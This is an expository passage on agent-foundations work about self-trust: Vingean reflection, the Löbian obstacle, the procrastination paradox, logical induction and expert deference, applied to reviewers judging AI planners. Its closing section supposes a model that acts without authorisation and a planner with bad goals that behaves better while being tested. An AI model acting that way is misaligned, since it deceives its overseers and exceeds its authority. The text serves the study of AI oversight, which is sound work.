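The parent has to use what Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call Vingean reflection, which means reasoning about what the successor will bring about without knowing its exact future actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff gave this problem a logical form in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). In outline, the parent reasons as follows:

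1. ∀b: Does(b) → □Good(b)
2. ∀b: □Good(b) → Good(b)
3. ∀b: Does(b) → Good(b)

The symbol ∀b means "for every action b", and the arrow means "if... then". Does(b) means that the successor takes action b, and Good(b) means that b serves the goal. The symbol □ means "the successor's system of logic can prove that". The first line means that the successor takes only actions it can prove to be good. The second means that any action it can prove to be good is good. The third line follows from these two and means that every action the successor takes will serve the goal.

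The argument mentions no particular action. Yudkowsky's 2016 entry *Vingean reflection* gives the rule that an agent should mention its successor's actions only "inside of quantifiers", which are phrases like "for every". People reason this way all the time. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of someone who plans a driving route through a new city but not each step, trusting their future self to work out the rest. A chess player who decides to think for another minute doesn't know what the thoughts will be, but expects them to be aimed at winning.

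The parent can establish the first line by reading the successor's program. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a design that would make that line true. One part of the agent, the suggester, is clever but not fully trusted. It proposes an action along with a proof that the action is at least as good as a safe default, such as doing nothing. A second part, the verifier, checks the proof. The agent takes the action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise.

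This is much like a reviewer checking a planner's work, and the verifier doesn't need to trust the suggester at all. But the parent is deciding whether to hand over to a successor that will go on checking proofs nobody has written yet, so it also needs the second line.

### The Löbian obstacle

The parent would like the successor to use the same system of logic, so that it could argue that its own reasoning is sound and the successor's must be too. But a consistent formal system that can do ordinary arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. Löb's theorem says that if such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the resulting difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

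Take P to be "draining the marsh is harmless", and suppose that the system does trust its own proofs of P. Logicians can construct a sentence L that says "if L is provable, then P". The argument then goes like this:

1. If L is provable, the system can prove L. By checking that proof, it can also prove that L is provable. Putting these together, it can prove P.
2. The system can follow step 1 for itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
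3. Because it trusts its proofs of P, it goes on to prove "if L is provable, then P".
4. That statement is L, so the system has now proved L.
5. It can check this proof too, so it knows that L is provable, and it concludes P.

A system that trusts all of its own proofs can prove any statement, including "0 = 1". In Fallenstein and Soares's design, such a system could prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, so the verifier would approve them all.

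An agent that keeps to a consistent system has the opposite problem. It can't establish the second line of the argument for a successor using the same system, so it can't justify even an obviously safe change to its own program. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a post written after a workshop at MIRI, describes odd results of this. In one, an agent proves an important theorem and writes it in a notebook because its memory is full. A week later it reads the entry and can tell that it must have proved the theorem, but it can't conclude that the theorem is true. In another, an agent with a strict safety rule may want to destroy itself because it can't prove that it will be safe tomorrow.

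One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker system. Suppose T₀ is the standard axioms of set theory, T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₇ can fully trust a successor that uses T₆. "Weaker" only means that T₆ proves fewer statements, so the successor can still have faster hardware and be much better at running the reservoir. But after seven replacements the agent is using T₀, and it can't justify an eighth in the same way.

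Nobody would ask a human reviewer for a formal proof that a planner is trustworthy, and Fallenstein and Soares say that reasoning about the world through formal logic is unrealistic. They used it because logic is a natural tool for reasoning about programs, and because they expected similar problems in other kinds of reasoning. The obstacle rules out complete certainty based on the argument "it reasons as I do, and I am sound", but a person can still think that a colleague with the same training is very probably right.

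### The button that nobody presses

An agent can also trust its successors too easily. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same position at the next step, with the same program.

In the procrastination paradox, the agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or find a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. The next version reasons the same way and waits too, as does every version after it, and the button is never pressed.

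*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* includes the objection that the paradox is just a faulty proof. Each agent leaves pressing the button to the next, but the chain never reaches an agent that has to press it. If the universe is finite, or the first agent builds a fixed end into the chain, some agent will press the button.

The objection is right when there is a deadline. If the button must be pressed by Friday, the agent acting on Friday can't wait, so every earlier agent can safely rely on it. But an agent that trusts its successors unconditionally has no reason to set a deadline, because it already believes one of them will press the button. An outside observer can see the fault in this reasoning, but that doesn't help an agent whose own rules allow the faulty step.

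*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that makes the fault precise. If an endless series of theories all include ordinary arithmetic, and each proves the next one sound, then all of them have only "nonstandard models". This means that they can be true only if there are extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Such a theory can include the claim that the button gets pressed at some step n without contradiction, even if the button isn't pressed at any ordinary-numbered step. Demski and Garrabrant accordingly describe agents that trust their future selves without reason as usually consistent but unsound.

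An agent limited to ordinary set theory can't prove that its next version will press the button, so it presses the button itself. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way set theory solves the procrastination paradox, and warn that removing the obstacle could bring the paradox back.

They also describe a partial solution in which the chain of trust can continue forever. Each theory trusts the next, but only about statements that say something holds at every time and that a computer could check for any given time. "The town never runs dry" is such a statement, as long as a computer can work out the reservoir's level on each day, but "Somebody will eventually repair the dam" is not. If every version of the agent keeps the town supplied on its own day, the town never runs dry, so each version can safely leave the next day to its successor. But if every version leaves the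 repair to its successor, the dam is never repaired, even though no version made an identifiable mistake on any particular day.

This difference is useful to human reviewers too. They can check every day whether a planner has kept a promise never to cut off the water. But if it promises to hand back control once conditions are right, they may never be able to show that it broke the promise unless they set a date.

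Goals that give later benefits less weight than earlier ones can also fit the restriction. The far future can then add at most a small, known amount to the total, so the agent can compare two actions by looking a finite distance ahead and allowing for that amount.

*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* says that some proposals already avoid both the obstacle and the paradox, and asks what is still wrong with them. Some require the agent to rewrite itself at every step to stay trustworthy. Another lets it trust an exact copy of itself, but only for some of its goals. The post asks whether an agent should be able to save time by adopting a decision it sees such a copy make. A commenter replied that somebody could then tell the agent it was about to take some action, and the agent would conclude that the action must be safe and take it. The commenter wanted a guarantee that some version of the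 agent had checked each decision. The post's author then specified that the copy must have made the decision on its own.

A team of reviewers can make the same mistake. The first reviewer may sign because the second is going to look at the plan, and the second may sign because the first did, so both approve it without reading it.

### Trust in degrees

Agents that reason with probabilities don't need to prove that their successors are sound. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The method treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and sets them so that no bettor using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The reasoner doesn't need to know every logical consequence of its beliefs, and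 its probabilities improve as it thinks for longer.

Such a reasoner learns to expect no change, on average, in its own beliefs. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that a program will halt, and expects that after a week of calculation it will put the chance at either 90% or 10%. It should then think it has a 62.5% chance of ending up at 90%, since 0.625 × 90% + 0.375 × 10% = 60%. It doesn't know whether the calculation will raise or lower its estimate, but it already trusts the calculation to be right.

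It also trusts its later self in roughly this sense:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

Here φ is any statement the reasoner is considering. Under the formula, if the reasoner learns that its later self will give φ a probability above p, it should now give φ a probability of at least about p. The sign ≳ allows for an error that shrinks as the reasoner keeps thinking. For example, if it learns that its later self will be more than 90% sure that the dam will hold, it should now be at least about 90% sure too, even though it doesn't know the calculation its later self will use.

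*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares probabilistic self-trust with the logician's version, in which whatever the reasoner proves is true. The probabilistic version gives the reasoner only limited-precision access to its future beliefs. Exact access would cause trouble with sentences like "my later probability for this sentence is below 50%", which would be true if the later self gave it less than 50% and false otherwise.

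Logical induction therefore shows that a reasoner can trust a better-informed version of itself to a high degree without contradiction. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and the reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything. The guarantee also covers only beliefs, so it doesn't show that a later self, let alone a different planner, will use its beliefs for the right purpose.

Using probabilities doesn't by itself prevent procrastination either. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier system by Christiano and others, which used probabilities to try to avoid the Löbian obstacle, was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

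*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) goes further by proving results about agents that maximize expected value. It defines one agent as trusting another if it wouldn't want to change the other's choices even if it could. This definition suits a reviewer with a veto, who trusts a planner completely if they would never expect to gain by vetoing its plans.

The first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its responses to every possible situation at the start. This agent never wants to alter itself, but only because it makes a single decision and so has no later decision-maker to trust. In another theorem, which is closer to Vingean reflection, the agent knows that its later action will be the best one according to its decision rule, but doesn't know which action that will be. It still sees no advantage in restricting its later choice.

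That theorem needs strong assumptions. Each change the agent could make to itself must affect its response to only one situation, and the agent must either know or overestimate how valuable its later choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare knowing this value to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that the assumption almost violates the principle the theorem was supposed to respect. A club player can predict an engine's average score from its rating, but not the exact value of its next move. Demski and colleagues call their results sketches. They conjecture that a version of logical induction could replace the strongest assumptions, but expect even the improved results to be "woefully unrealistic".

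This work separates three beliefs that a reviewer would have to justify, though it provides no test to run on a real planner. The beliefs are that the planner acts only on what it has good grounds to think will serve its goal, that those grounds are reliable, and that the reviewer shares the goal. The parent agent justifies the first by reading the successor's program. Developers of a system whose behaviour comes from training have no comparable code to read, so they have to rely on tests and past behaviour.

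### Letting an expert's beliefs decide

*Deference Done Better* (2021), by Kevin Dorst, Benjamin Levinstein and colleagues, gives a more practical account of when someone's grounds are reliable enough. On this account, you defer to an expert if you would rather make any decision using their opinions than your own. The expert supplies the probabilities, and you still decide what counts as a good result.

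They show that this is equivalent to a condition that they call Total Trust:

E_you(X | E_expert(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

X is any quantity you care about, such as the profit from an investment, and E is the estimate that you or the expert would give for it. Under the condition, if you learned that the expert's estimate was at least t, your own should also be at least t, for every X and t. This closely resembles the self-trust formula for logical induction, with another person in place of the later self.

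Suppose one of two options gains 10 and the other loses 10, and you have no idea which is which. An expert always says that one of them has an 80% chance of being the good one, so the expert's estimate for that option is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If the expert's pick is the good one 80% of the time, your estimate should also be 6. If it is the good one only 60% of the time, your estimate should be 2, and the condition fails.

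Even in the second case, following the expert beats tossing a coin, which gains nothing on average. But if there were a third option that was certain to gain 3, someone relying on the overconfident expert's beliefs would still pick the favourite, because 6 is more than 3, when they would do better to take the 3. A reviewer might therefore be right to use a planner's judgement to choose between two routes, but wrong to use it to decide whether to make the journey at all.

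Trust can also depend on the situation. In most positions, an amateur who knows about the ring trap can rely on KataGo's estimate of who is winning, but not when a ring of KataGo's stones is in danger. Total Trust has to hold for every quantity, so one known weakness of this kind breaks it.

Dorst and colleagues developed Total Trust partly to deal with experts who aren't certain that they deserve to be trusted. An older rule says you should adopt all of an expert's exact probabilities once you learn them. This fails if the expert is unsure what the best-informed probabilities are, because you would then be certain of something the expert is unsure of. Total Trust allows for this uncertainty, so the reviewer doesn't need the planner to be certain of its own reliability. This is useful because Löb's theorem implies that a consistent, sufficiently strong formal system can't prove that everything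 it proves is true.

### Letting someone else choose

Total Trust is about adopting someone else's beliefs, whereas a planner that proposes a plan has already combined its beliefs with its own goals. Suppose you face the same two options, with no third option and no chance to inspect either. A chooser who knows which is which is worth +10 to you if it shares your aims and −10 if it wants the opposite. Its beliefs are the same in both cases, so you could trust them completely in either case if you could find out what they were.

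If p is the chance that the chooser shares your aims, letting it decide is worth 20p − 10 on average, which is 6 at 80% and 0 at 50%. The more the chooser knows, the larger the expected gain or loss. If it can identify the better option only 60% of the time, its choice is worth an average of 1.2 when you are 80% confident that it shares your aims, and −0.4 when you are 40% confident. With a chooser that always identifies the better option, those values become 6 and −2.

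With only two options, you could benefit from a known opponent's recommendation by taking the other option, provided the opponent didn't expect you to. This stops working when there are many options. If only one of a hundred plans is good and an opponent recommends a bad one, ruling it out still leaves ninety-nine to choose from, so you learn very little.

Aghion and Tirole's study of companies, the source of the distinction between formal and real authority, deals with choosers whose aims partly overlap. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and then picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. Otherwise she has to rely on the subordinate, who has found out with probability e and proposes his own favourite. That project is worth only a fraction α of B to her. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, she can expect

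E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

If B is 10, α is one half, E is 30% and e is 80%, this comes to 5.8, nearly half of it from projects she approves without understanding them.

Aghion and Tirole point out that if she investigates more to regain control, the subordinate has less reason to look for good projects, because he expects her to overrule him. If she raises E to 50% and his e drops to 20%, her total falls to 5.5, even though she has spent more time investigating. A boss may therefore do better by staying busy with other things, or even by giving the subordinate the formal right to decide, so that he makes more effort.

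It isn't clear that an AI planner would lose motivation this way, so that argument for looking less closely may not apply. Much also depends on α being positive. A company can usually assume some overlap, because a subordinate wants to keep his job and can't gain much if the firm collapses. The reviewer of an AI planner has to find evidence of the overlap.

### Approving a whole system

A developer deciding whether to release an AI model has to judge the whole system rather than any one plan. Suppose the model sometimes acts without authorisation in the developer's own tests.

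Releasing the model would mean approving in advance whatever it did for its users, on tasks the developer has never seen. The developer would need to believe, roughly, that every action the model takes will stay within its authority. The tests are evidence against this, so the developer can refuse to release the model without examining what it would do on any particular task.

Good test results would support the statement much less strongly than bad ones would undermine it. Suppose the developer runs 1,000 independent tests on another model and finds no violation. The true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, because at that rate 1,000 tests would find no violation about one time in twenty. Over a million similar tasks, that rate would mean about 3,000 violations. This calculation also assumes the model behaves with its users as it did in the tests, but a planner with bad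 goals would have a reason to behave better while it was being tested.
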